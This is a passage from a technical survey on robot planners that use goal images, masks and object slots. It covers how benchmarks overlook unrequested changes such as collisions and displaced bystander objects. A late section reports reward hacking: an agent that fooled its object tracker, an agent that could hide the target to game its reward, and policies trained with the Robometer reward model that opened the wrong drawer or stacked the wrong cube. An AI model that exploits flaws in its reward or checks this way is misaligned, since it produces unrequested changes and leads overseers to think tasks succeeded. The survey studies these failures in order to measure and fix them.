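| Moving the block, filter using camera images | 40% | 46% |
| Moving the block, filter using exact positions | 60% | 46% |
| Wiping, no filter | 62% | 84% |
| Wiping, filter using camera images | 6% | 72% |

(For wiping, success is the share of the dirt that the robot removed.) The filter prevents some collisions but greatly reduces task success. It seems to have little use in the wiping task, where the robot stops wiping and still hits the forbidden objects in most runs.

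However, the filter did distinguish forbidden objects from unmentioned ones. When Tabbara and colleagues steered the block-moving robot towards a forbidden object, it made contact in 26% of trials, compared with 74% for an unmentioned object. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, the rates were closer, at 52% and 60%.

These experiments used the simulator to decide when the robot had come too close to an object. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could replace the simulator, by having eleven of them classify whether the robot had disturbed a named object. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the disturbances and correctly classified 95% of the undisturbed cases. Several others classified almost every case as undisturbed. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on such labels would learn to accept many disturbances.

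When a robot can't recognise harm by itself, it can ask a person, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends this idea by having the robot learn from the answers. The robot chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to request based on how much it expects to learn about side effects. In one example, it learns to reach its goal without breaking vases.

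## Do the usual tests notice changes nobody asked for?

Nearly every result so far has been a success rate, which varies with the parts of the final scene that the test checks. PushT, OGBench and Meta-World, the benchmarks many of these planners share, differ on whether the robot's own pose counts toward success. None of them separately scores changes to objects that aren't part of the task.

### What the common benchmarks count

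PushT comes closest to testing a whole-image goal. Its official criterion, which Jia and colleagues call full success, limits the joint position error of the block and the pusher to 20 units on a canvas 512 units wide. They also report object success, which only requires the block to be within 20 units and 20 degrees of its goal. On 64 development tasks, DINO-WM's top-ranked candidate plan achieved object success on 53 and full success on 44. So in at least nine tasks, the plan put the block in place but failed the official test, presumably because of the pusher's position.

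The choice of criterion can change which planner looks better. On 96 official test episodes, DINO-WM's ordinary search achieved full success in 62 and object success in 79. A version restricted to plans that end with the pusher at its goal scored 75 on both. The restricted version is clearly better by the official criterion, full success, but slightly worse if only the block matters. A partial goal that covered only the block would also be at a disadvantage on PushT, because its objective would not include moving the pusher to its position in the goal image.

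By contrast, *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a complete state or image as its goal, but success in the manipulation tasks depends only on the objects. In the cube tasks, each cube has to be close enough to its goal position, and neither the cubes' orientation nor the arm's pose matters. The image versions also make the arm transparent so that it doesn't hide the cubes. This probably makes the arm count for less in a whole-image cost than a solid arm would.

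With several cubes on the table, this criterion catches some collateral changes, because every cube has a goal position and a cube that was already in place has to be there at the end. But the episode stops as soon as all the cubes are in place, and if the arm knocks a cube away and fetches it back, that only makes the episode longer. With a single cube, there is no other cube to disturb.

Meta-World's success thresholds, which Sakib and colleagues used for their exchange rate, apply to the object, or to the hand in tasks that only involve reaching. Jia and colleagues applied a stricter rule, covering both the object and the hand, to short Meta-World tasks. DINO-WM's planner succeeded in 45 of 112 tasks under this rule, although it placed the object correctly in 80.

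The stricter rule also affected a comparison between two ways of using recorded demonstrations. One method executed the average of the 30 most similar recorded action sequences, and the other used recordings as starting points for the planner's search. On 168 new tasks, averaging fully succeeded on 127 and the planner on 100. Most of that advantage came from putting the hand in the right place. When only the object counted, the lead shrank from 27 tasks to 9, a difference that could be chance.

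### Failures that a better goal cost can't repair

A success rate also doesn't show why a planner failed. Jia and colleagues took tasks for which they already had a sequence of actions that works, and calculated the planner's own cost for this known solution. They then sorted the failures into two kinds:

- In a search failure, the known solution has a lower cost than every plan the planner tried. The cost would have picked the good plan, but the search never found one.
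- In a scoring failure, the planner tried at least one plan that it rated as good as the known solution or better.

On the PushT development tasks, 17 of the 20 failures to achieve full success were search failures. To check this, 900 of the 9,000 candidate plans from each search were run in the simulator. A perfect choice among those 900 would have raised full success from 44 tasks to only 47.

A mask changes how the planner scores its candidates, so with the same candidates it could fix at most the three scoring failures. The limit may be slightly higher, because the cross-entropy method also uses the scores to decide where to sample next. A cost that fell steadily as the block approached its goal might lead the search to plans it never reached with the whole-image cost. Still, most of these failures are weak evidence against the whole-image cost, because it gave the right plan a better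 score. When Jia and colleagues added recorded action sequences to the final candidates and left the cost unchanged, full successes on the 96 official episodes rose from 62 to 78.

The share of failures that are scoring failures depends on the task. When the goal was twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's PushT failures were scoring failures, and on Meta-World all 67 were. A scoring failure doesn't always mean that the goal cost should change. On Meta-World, the known solutions have a real cost of zero, but their predicted cost was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the planner's choices. The main fault there is in the predictions, and a masked cost would still rely on them.

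### Putting a room back in order

Research on robots that tidy rooms considered unrequested changes earlier. In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring a robot by the share of target conditions it meets "while not doing any harm to other parts of the scene".

Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Room Rearrangement*, gave this idea an exact form. Their agent explores a simulated room, after which they change the position or openness of one to five objects, and the agent has to restore them. Let $M_{\text{start}}$ be the set of objects that are out of place when the agent begins to tidy, and $M_{\text{end}}$ the set that are out of place when it stops. The strict score is

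$$\text{strict score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M_{\text{end}} \text{ contains an object that is not in } M_{\text{start}} \\ 1 - |M_{\text{end}}|\,/\,|M_{\text{start}}| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that restores four of five objects scores 0.8. If it also leaves a vase somewhere new, it scores 0, the same as an agent that did nothing.

The score ignores small shifts. A movable object counts as in place if its bounding box and the box at its goal position share at least half of the volume they cover together. A glass 8 cm wide can slide about 2.7 cm, a third of its width, and still pass. A mug that stands upside down in the right place also passes, but a broken object never does. Because the score compares only the start and the end, the agent can also move something out of the way and put it back without affecting the score.

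*SplatR* (2024) reports the strict score alongside a lenient one that only counts restored objects. The gap between the two indicates how much of an agent's tidying came with new disorder.

The agents that Weihs and colleagues trained did badly. In the easier version of the task, the agent sees the tidy room from its current position at every step, in effect getting a new goal image each time. The best agent had a strict score of 8.9% in unfamiliar rooms. In the harder version, where the agent has to remember the tidy room, the best score was 1.4%. A hand-written program with access to the full state scored 91.2%. The best agent in the easier version also left rooms about 4% further from their goal state than it found them, on a measure that includes both newly disturbed objects and misplaced objects it made worse.

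Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, introduced measures of how much the agent disturbs. The benchmark consists of 100 simulated household activities. The main score is the share of the goal's facts that are true, so the goals are partial in the same way as those of STRIPS. Among the secondary measures are two kinds of disarrangement:

- Kinematic disarrangement is how far the agent has displaced things.
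- Logical disarrangement is how much it has changed the facts that describe the scene.

Either measure can be summed over the whole task or taken between two moments, such as the start and the end. The definitions don't separate requested changes from side effects, so a robot that puts away twenty toys causes a lot of disarrangement just by doing its job. Srivastava, Li and colleagues also recorded 500 human demonstrations, and comparing the robot with a person doing the same activity partly solves this problem.

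The competition built on this benchmark no longer lists disarrangement among its measures. In 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge ranked entries by the share of goal facts achieved over 50 tasks, with time, distance travelled and hand movement as secondary measures. The winner, Robot Learning Collective, scored 26%. The *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 cover 100 tasks and use the same three measures to break ties. A robot that broke a vase would keep its score unless the goal mentioned the vase.

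A newer fetching task has a similar gap. In *Audio-Visual Rearrangement*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent bring objects to whichever person had asked for them. It succeeded in 17.0% of trials in unfamiliar homes, and the only other measure they define is the number of steps. When success rates are this low, it makes sense to look first at whether the robot can do the task at all. But once they rise, these tests can't show whether robots have also become more careful.

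### Counting contact with other objects

Benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions have recently begun to count collisions. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built SafeLIBERO from 16 tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. They added everyday objects as obstacles, either near the target or directly in the robot's path, and randomised the positions over 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can hit an obstacle and still complete its task. The two main scores are the share of tasks completed and the share of episodes without a collision.

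| | Tasks completed | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.8% | 17.1% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 67.5% | 68.9% |

π0.5 is a policy trained on robot data. Even if every collision-free episode was a success, the robot must have collided with something in at least 40.7% of all episodes and still completed the task. That is at least 70% of its successes. A table that listed only task success would hide all of these collisions.

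AEGIS is a safety filter by the same researchers. A vision-language model selects one obstacle as the most dangerous, and the filter then changes the robot's actions as little as possible to keep the gripper away from it. Avoiding collisions also helped the robot complete its tasks, partly because knocked-over obstacles could hide the target. So a success rate does reflect some damage, when that damage gets in the robot's way. On the longest tasks, however, the filter reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu, Liu and colleagues observed that detours can take the robot into positions that are rare in its training data, from which it may not recover.

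Given the two percentages for AEGIS, the robot could have completed its task without a collision anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5% of the time. Later papers that use SafeLIBERO therefore report this combined rate directly. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes it the main score and counts contact with any object other than the target as a collision. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports it.

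Researchers disagree about some details of the test, so collision rates from different papers may not be comparable. *DetAug* (2026) left out several SafeLIBERO tasks as infeasible because every recorded way of handling the object would have led to a collision. All the methods tested had scored close to zero on those tasks. *VLPSA* (2026) checks every simulated contact to separate real ones from those caused only by the simulator's simplified shapes. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a separate benchmark with automatically generated scenes, also found a clear gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. More varied training data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

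Contact is a crude measure of unrequested changes. A gripper fails the test whether it brushes a milk carton or sweeps a glass off the table, and the score doesn't record where either object ended up.

### Two scores instead of one

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, measured movement instead of contact. They recorded how far the target had moved towards its goal and, separately, how far the other objects ended from where they started. They also measured the total length of the other objects' paths. These are their results for the six policies that they tested on all four parts of the original LIBERO:

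| Policy | Tasks completed | Final displacement of other objects | Path length of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0% | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1% | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 0.211 | 0.687 |
| X-VLA | 95.8% | 0.220 | 0.736 |
| FastWAM | 95.3% | 0.212 | 0.673 |
| π0 | 66.9% | 0.225 | 0.814 |

Cosmos Policy and π0.5 differ by 1.4 percentage points in success and by a factor of 19 in how far they displaced other objects. The exact factor is uncertain because Mai and colleagues could compute the object measures only for episodes in which they could decode the target's state, and these episodes may differ between policies. The large displacements are also surprising because objects in LIBERO rarely collide with the arm, which is why Hu, Liu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO. A few objects that moved very far could account for much of the average. But even if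 the difference were much smaller, the success rates would not show it.

For agents with goal images, the same idea leads to two scores. Let $G$ be the set of objects that the person wants changed and $K$ the set of bystanders:

$$E_{\text{request}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} d(s_{T,k},\, g_k), \qquad E_{\text{bystander}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} d(s_{T,k},\, s_{0,k})$$

Here $s_{T,k}$ is the true final state of object $k$, $g_k$ is its goal and $s_{0,k}$ is its starting state. The first score is the error on the requested changes, and the second is the displacement of the bystanders. The robot's arm counts in neither score unless the person asked for a particular pose. The second score makes the same comparison as a side-effect penalty, but it uses the real outcome and includes every bystander, even those the planner's cost left out.

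Suppose the mug has to move 50 cm and the glass is the only bystander. Here is how different tests would score four outcomes, with the two errors in centimetres:

| Outcome | Mug and arm must match | Only the mug must match | Strict score | Mug in place without collision | $E_{\text{request}}$ | $E_{\text{bystander}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in place, glass untouched, arm elsewhere | fail | pass | 1 | pass | 0 | 0 |
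| Mug in place, glass shoved 20 cm, arm as photographed | pass | pass | 0 | fail | 0 | 20 |
| The same, but the robot pushes the glass back | pass | pass | 1 | fail | 0 | 0 |
| The robot does nothing | fail | fail | 0 | fail | 50 | 0 |

The best outcome fails the first test, which resembles PushT's, while the shoved glass passes. The strict score and the collision test both detect the shove, but they give it the same mark as doing nothing. The two errors distinguish these cases, but they don't detect that a glass was shoved and then pushed back. A path length would record that movement as 40 cm.

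Neither error means much without the other, since a robot that never moves has a perfect bystander score. It also makes sense to report the largest displacement, because the average can hide a serious accident. If only one of ten bystanders moves, and it moves 20 cm, $E_{\text{bystander}}$ is just 2 cm. As with the side-effect penalty, $d$ has to include tilt.

If a goal mask raises the success rate on a cluttered table from 60% to 90%, the planner may have stopped moving the clutter back toward its positions in the photograph, leaving more of its effort for the mug. Or the whole-image cost may have been steering the arm around the glass, and the masked planner now takes the direct route through it. Both changes bring the mug closer to its goal, and with a tolerance as wide as the 15 cm in Liu and Ding's tests, the mug's position would count as a success in either case. The bystander score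 should fall in the first case and rise in the second, which distinguishes the two.

Two kinds of trial would test this directly. In the first, the glass stands well clear of the mug's path, but the goal image shows it somewhere else. A whole-image planner can match the goal image better by moving the glass, and a good mask removes that incentive. In the second, the glass stands close to the path, exactly where the goal image shows it. A whole-image planner is penalized for moving the glass, but a mask that covers only the mug removes that penalty. A planner that also has to keep the glass where it started should have a low bystander score in both kinds of trial.

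## What does the agent miss when the mask or the slots are wrong?

A goal that covers only the mug works only if the agent knows which part of the image is the mug. Liu and Ding took their masks from a simulator, and many of the slot experiments used a few objects that look nothing alike. On a real table, a detector may mark the wrong mug, or one slot may contain both the mug and a glass.

Suppose the person has chosen the mug, and the goal cost compares where its mask or slot is in the predicted scene with where it is in the goal image. The main errors are these:

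| Error | What the goal cost compares | What the robot then does | Does the task visibly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mask misses the mug | nothing | moves at random, unless it stops | yes |
| The mask is too large | the mug and some of its surroundings | puts the mug slightly off target | only if the tolerance is tight |
| The mask marks another mug | the wrong mug | moves the wrong mug | yes, unless the mugs are identical |
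| The arm hides the mug in the goal image | nothing, or only the visible part | has no reliable destination | yes |
| The mug and the glass share a slot | a mixture of the two | may move either or both | not always |
| The mug is split over two slots | one part of the mug | usually moves the whole mug | rarely |
| The mug and the glass swap slots | the glass with the mug's goal | moves the glass to the mug's goal | yes |

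These errors usually make the task fail when they concern the target, but they are harder to notice when they concern another object, such as the glass. A planner needs a mask or slot for the glass to keep it in place. If the detector misses the glass, the planner treats it as free to move and may knock it over while still bringing the mug to its goal, which can leave the success rate unchanged.

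*Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) includes one benchmark scene with a drawer, a window, two buttons and a cube. The success test checks every object except the cube, so a robot whose slots had lost the cube could sweep it off the table and still pass.

### Errors in a mask

When the mask misses the mug completely, every plan gets the same score. The search then picks one arbitrarily, so the arm moves at random instead of staying still. It is safer to stop when the mask is empty, as DOCK does when the goal image hides the object. Missing only the handle matters much less, because the handle moves with the rest of the mug.

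A mask that is too large shifts the goal. Suppose the mask in the goal image covers the mug's six patches and six patches of its shadow, centred 10 cm to the left. The mask's centre is then 5 cm left of the mug. If the mask in the predicted scene leaves out the shadow, the robot will put the mug 5 cm too far left, which would be within the 12 cm tolerance that Goswami and colleagues use for cubes. If both masks include a similar shadow, the error mostly cancels. If the extra patches belong to the gripper, the goal again includes part of the arm's photographed pose.

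When the wrong mug is marked, the planner's cost falls steadily and reaches zero once that mug arrives at the goal. Nothing in the planner's own numbers indicates a mistake, even though the robot has moved the wrong mug 50 cm and hasn't done what was asked.

Masks can also change from one frame to the next. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) found that policies failed to learn from masks made by a detector and a segmentation model. The researchers partly blame this instability, but the policies also received no information about where the objects were, so it's hard to say how much the masks contributed to the failure.

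### One slot for the mug and the glass

If one slot covers the mug and the glass equally, and the patch features record position, pooling them gives the average of the two positions. Let $m$ and $g$ be the positions of the mug and the glass along the table in centimetres. The mug starts at 30 and the glass at 60, and the photograph shows them at 80 and 60. The average in the photograph is 70, so the cost is

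$$C = \left(\frac{m+g}{2} - 70\right)^2$$

| Mug | Glass | Cost | Is the person content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 625 | no, this is the start |
| 80 | 60 | 0 | yes |
| 30 | 110 | 0 | no, only the glass has moved |
| 55 | 85 | 0 | no, each has moved 25 cm |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | no, the glass has moved 20 cm |
| 60 | 80 | 0 | no, the mug is 20 cm short |

Every arrangement with $m + g = 140$ has zero cost. If the glass is easier to reach, the planner may move it instead of the mug. If the arm shoves the glass 20 cm on the way, the planner can make up for it by stopping the mug 20 cm early.

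Incidental differences also affect the result again, because the old position of the glass influences where the mug goes even though the person selected only the mug. Suppose the glass stood at 70 in the photograph and someone has since moved it to 60. The target average is now 75, so a robot that leaves the glass alone will take the mug to 90, 10 cm too far. The designer also can't tell the planner to move the mug and keep the glass where it is, because both instructions would apply to the same slot.

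Real slots contain many numbers and could record two positions separately, so the ambiguity may be less severe than in this example. But Chapin and colleagues found that merging was associated with worse control. When they added unfamiliar objects to Meta-World scenes, features of those objects leaked into the slots for the target and the gripper. They then trained a separate policy for each of several slot counts, keeping the encoder frozen. In the cluttered scenes, success was 34% with four slots and 60% with twenty.

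In clean scenes, though, using more than ten slots lowered success from 76% to about 61%. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the extra slots split objects into parts, and that the policy had trouble picking out the useful slots. A designer who doesn't know how much clutter to expect therefore has no safe number of slots to choose.

### Split and swapped slots

*Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) explains that slot attention lets several slots share an object as long as the reconstruction improves. The paper proposes starting training with few slots and adding more where the reconstruction is poor. *When Slots Compete* (2026) instead merges slots whose masks overlap.

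Splitting the mug across slots is fairly harmless when the goal covers only the mug. If the person selects a slot that covers the left half, moving that half to its goal brings the right half along, though the cost may be less sensitive to which way the mug faces. Splits matter more when the cost sums over all the slots. An arm split across three slots adds three terms to the sum, which restores some of the imbalance that slots were supposed to remove.

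Swaps often begin when something hides an object. In *Dual-State Slot Attention*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trace them partly to the averaging step of slot attention. Suppose the arm covers the mug, and the mug's slot gets only 5% of the attention from each patch on the glass and none from anywhere else. Averaging divides by the slot's total share, so even these small shares produce a full-strength average over the glass. The mug's slot now describes the glass, and may stay with it when the mug reappears.

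Their remedy multiplies each weight by the square root of the original share. When that share is 5%, the slot's update shrinks to 22% of its former size. Each slot also has a second vector that changes more slowly and records which object the slot is following. On 53 simulated clips in which an object disappears completely and comes back, this approach separated and followed the objects slightly better than the best earlier method. On real videos, the score for keeping the same label on the same object rose from 14.8 to 28.7 out of 100, so swaps are still common.

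Nazirjonov and colleagues use a planner that pairs slots by number, so if the slots for the glass and the mug were swapped, it would compare the glass with the mug's goal. Hungarian matching can correct such a swap if the objects look different enough.

### How much slot quality matters for planning

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov and colleagues measured how slot quality affects planning. They saved SlotContrast, a slot encoder for video, at several stages of training, so some versions divided scenes more cleanly than others. They trained the same type of world model on each version and kept the planner fixed. On PushT, success rose with both of the usual quality scores, with correlations of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO, but the gains levelled off once the slots were good. Later versions of the encoder may also have improved in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove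 that cleaner slots caused all of the gain.

They also compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, an encoder whose slots split the PushT objects and mix them with the background. Some world models received the pusher's position as an extra input (proprioception). Some learned with up to two slots hidden from the predictor, as in *Causal-JEPA*. These are the success rates on PushT:

| Slots | Extra position input | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
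|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (SlotContrast) | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| Clean (SlotContrast) | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Poor (VideoSAUR) | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Poor (VideoSAUR) | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The model did as well with poor slots as with clean ones only when it had both the extra input and the masked training. Masked training alone made both encoders worse. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that it teaches the model to rely on the pusher's known position instead of on the visible interactions between objects. If so, the gain in *Causal-JEPA* from hiding objects is weaker evidence of reasoning over objects than it seemed.

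The poor slots reached a surprising 74.7% without any help, probably because the goal cost adds up all the slots. If part of the block ends up in the background's slot, its position still counts in the sum. A goal that selects only the block's slot would lose that part, so this experiment probably understates how much poor slots would harm a partial goal.

Clean slots also helped when the PushT objects had new colours. The slot-based planner kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. But every model failed when the objects had new shapes. A differently shaped block responds differently to a push, so the predictions are wrong even if the slots are right.

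On OGBench-Cube, the quality scores were high from the start, and training the encoder further soon stopped improving success. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to the scores, which mostly reflect the large robot arm and give little information about the cube.

### What the quality scores overlook

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, looks at pairs of pixels that belong to objects and leaves out the background. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that are together in both the true masks and the slots, $E$ the number expected by chance, and $M$ the average number of pairs that are together in each of the two divisions. Then

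$$\text{FG-ARI} = \frac{A - E}{M - E}$$

FG-ARI is 1 for a perfect division and about 0 for a random one. For videos, it treats all frames as one large image, so the score drops if slots swap objects between frames. The other score, mean best overlap (mBO), takes the slot mask that best fits each object, divides the area the mask and object share by the total area they cover, and averages the result over all objects. *TSA* (2026) notes that mBO is more sensitive to slots that spill into the background.

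We can work out both scores for the table scene, with 30 patches for the arm, six each for the mug and the glass, and 154 for the background:

| Error | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The mug and the glass share a slot | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The mug is in the arm's slot | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| The mug is in the background's slot | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| The arm is split into two equal halves | 0.50 | 0.83 |

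FG-ARI is lowest when the arm is split, which hardly matters to a mug-only goal. It is perfect when the background's slot absorbs the mug, because the mug's patches are still in a different slot from the arm's and the glass's. The arm also accounts for 435 of the 465 pairs of patches that belong together, and the mug for 15. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) also objects that pixel-based scores favour large objects.

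mBO gives each object equal weight and does register the lost mug. But with ten objects on the table, losing one completely would lower the score by only about 0.1. Tran and colleagues recommend reporting several scores together. In one of their examples, a single slot covers the entire image, which gives an FG-ARI of 1.0 and an mBO of 0.147. For a partial goal, it would be more useful to report the overlap for the target and for each bystander separately.

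### Small cubes that disappear

Goswami and colleagues trained slots on DINOv2 patch features for WorldDP, a planner for tasks with several stages, and found that small cubes often merged into the slot for the robot or the background. This would be especially harmful in WorldDP because its goal cost leaves out those two slots, so a cube that merged into either would be missing from the goal.

Their remedy is to supervise the slots during training. SAM 2 draws a mask for the robot, the background and each object, and a patch counts as part of an object if the object covers more than 15% of it. Training then penalises the difference between these masks and those of the slots, using the Tversky loss:

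$$L = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP + 0.99\,FN + 0.01\,FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of patches that the slot correctly covers, $FN$ the number it misses and $FP$ the number it wrongly includes. For a cube that fills four patches, the loss is 0.50 if the slot misses two of them, but only 0.01 if it covers all four and four extra patches. Smaller objects also get somewhat more weight, so an object a fifth the size of another gets about 1.4 times as much.

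This strongly discourages missing a cube, but it risks making the masks too large. Competition between slots limits that risk, since any patch the cube's slot takes from the glass counts as a miss for the glass. The designer must also choose in advance which objects get a mask, so the method no longer discovers objects by itself.

With these slots, WorldDP put all three cubes in place in 29% of trials, compared with 3% when its planner scored plans using the image's features instead. The comparison supports leaving the arm and the background out of the goal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of supervising the masks.

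Small objects don't always need this help. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a robot policy used seven slots for each camera view. The largest slot covered 122 of the 196 patches, mostly tabletop, while smaller slots precisely covered a cube and a goal marker.

### When the agent profits from the error

An error that lowers the goal cost is worse than one that raises it, because the planner searches for low costs. SMORL's agent, for example, learned to make the tracker mistake its arm for the object.

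Covering the target could work in a similar way when the weights come from the predicted scene. Hiding half of the mug would remove about half of the terms from the cost. Liu and Ding penalised plans that hid the object, so their results don't show how often a planner would choose such plans without the penalty. Wang and colleagues warn of a related weakness in ROLL. If many training images hide the object, the agent will also practise on goals that hide it. An empty picture best matches such a goal, so an agent without a memory of earlier frames could earn a high reward by covering the object with its arm.

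*Grasp Anything* (2024) addresses occlusion directly by giving a robot hand an extra reward in proportion to how much of the target the camera can see. The reward for a fully visible target had a weight of 20, compared with 50 for completing the task.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurements of an agent exploiting a mistake about objects. They trained policies with Robometer, a model that uses a robot's camera images to score how well it has followed an instruction. Robometer uses no explicit mask, but it still has to identify the object the instruction refers to. In one simulated task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Opening the upper drawer instead counted as a wrong-object failure.

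| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures | Change in all runs that opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +15.7 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +5.0 points |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | +4.7 points |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate, but almost half of the gain came from runs in which the robot made an unrequested change by opening both drawers. The share of these runs, which are included in the last column, rose by 4.8 points. The first column alone doesn't show this.

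Before training, when given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of the failures were runs in which the robot got little done. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how training shifts a policy that must stay close to its starting point. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial share of outcome $c$ and $r$ is the reward, the new share is

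$$p(c) \propto p_0(c)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. At first, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. That overall average was 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so both grew. If we give every run the average reward for its outcome and set $\beta$ to 0.5, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures. The actual shares after training were 27% and 25%.

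The effect was larger when the robot had to stack a bright red cube that stood next to a similar red one. In one arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. The effect also carried over from simulation to a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer and in 10% after training with the true signal.

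To fix this, after each run they use the simulator to put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, render the images again and score them with Robometer. Moving the wrong object then earns no reward. In the stacking arrangement above, wrong-object stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Much like a goal mask, the repair makes the reward ignore unnamed objects but doesn't discourage the agent from moving them. In the drawer task, runs that opened the wrong drawer still became 4.7 points more common. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but this failed because successful runs often nudged the other drawers. A penalty that tolerates small movements might work better.

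### Catching a bad mask before the robot moves

The simplest check is to outline the selected object in the camera view and let the person confirm it. This would catch a wrong mug, a missing one or a slot that includes the glass, but not a swap that happens later, when the arm passes in front of the mug.

A robot could also decide for itself when to ask for clarification, but vision-language models usually don't do so without better prompts. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,069 requests that a robot should not carry out as stated. Some referred to an object that wasn't there, and others to "the wooden block" when there were several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 16.5%. Better prompts raised the Robotics-ER rate to 93.6%. A robot that refused every request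 would score 100% on this test, so the improvement is useful only if the robot still carries out clear requests.

*RoboProbe* (2026) describes a checker that inspects masks in generated robot videos for places where they spill onto neighbouring parts. It marks those places, and the segmentation model segments the object again. If a mask is missing, the checker can request a new one from a clearer frame. If it can't assess the contact between robot and object, it abstains. The checker was built to evaluate videos, but the same procedure could run before a robot acts.

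*Embodied Uncertainty-Aware Object Segmentation* (2024) keeps several possible segmentations of each uncertain region, with a confidence for each, instead of a single mask. For the merged slot, one would show a single object and another would show a mug and a glass. The robot can then choose actions that help it find out which is right.

If something partly hides the target, moving the camera may be enough. The robot in *EgoReveal* (2026) moves its camera sideways until it can see the whole object before reaching for it. Two objects that touch may look like one from every side. *rt-RISeg* (2025) has the robot push things and group the parts that move together. This could reveal that the mug and the glass are separate. But the robot may have to move the glass to find out, so the method selects pushes that disturb the scene as little as possible.
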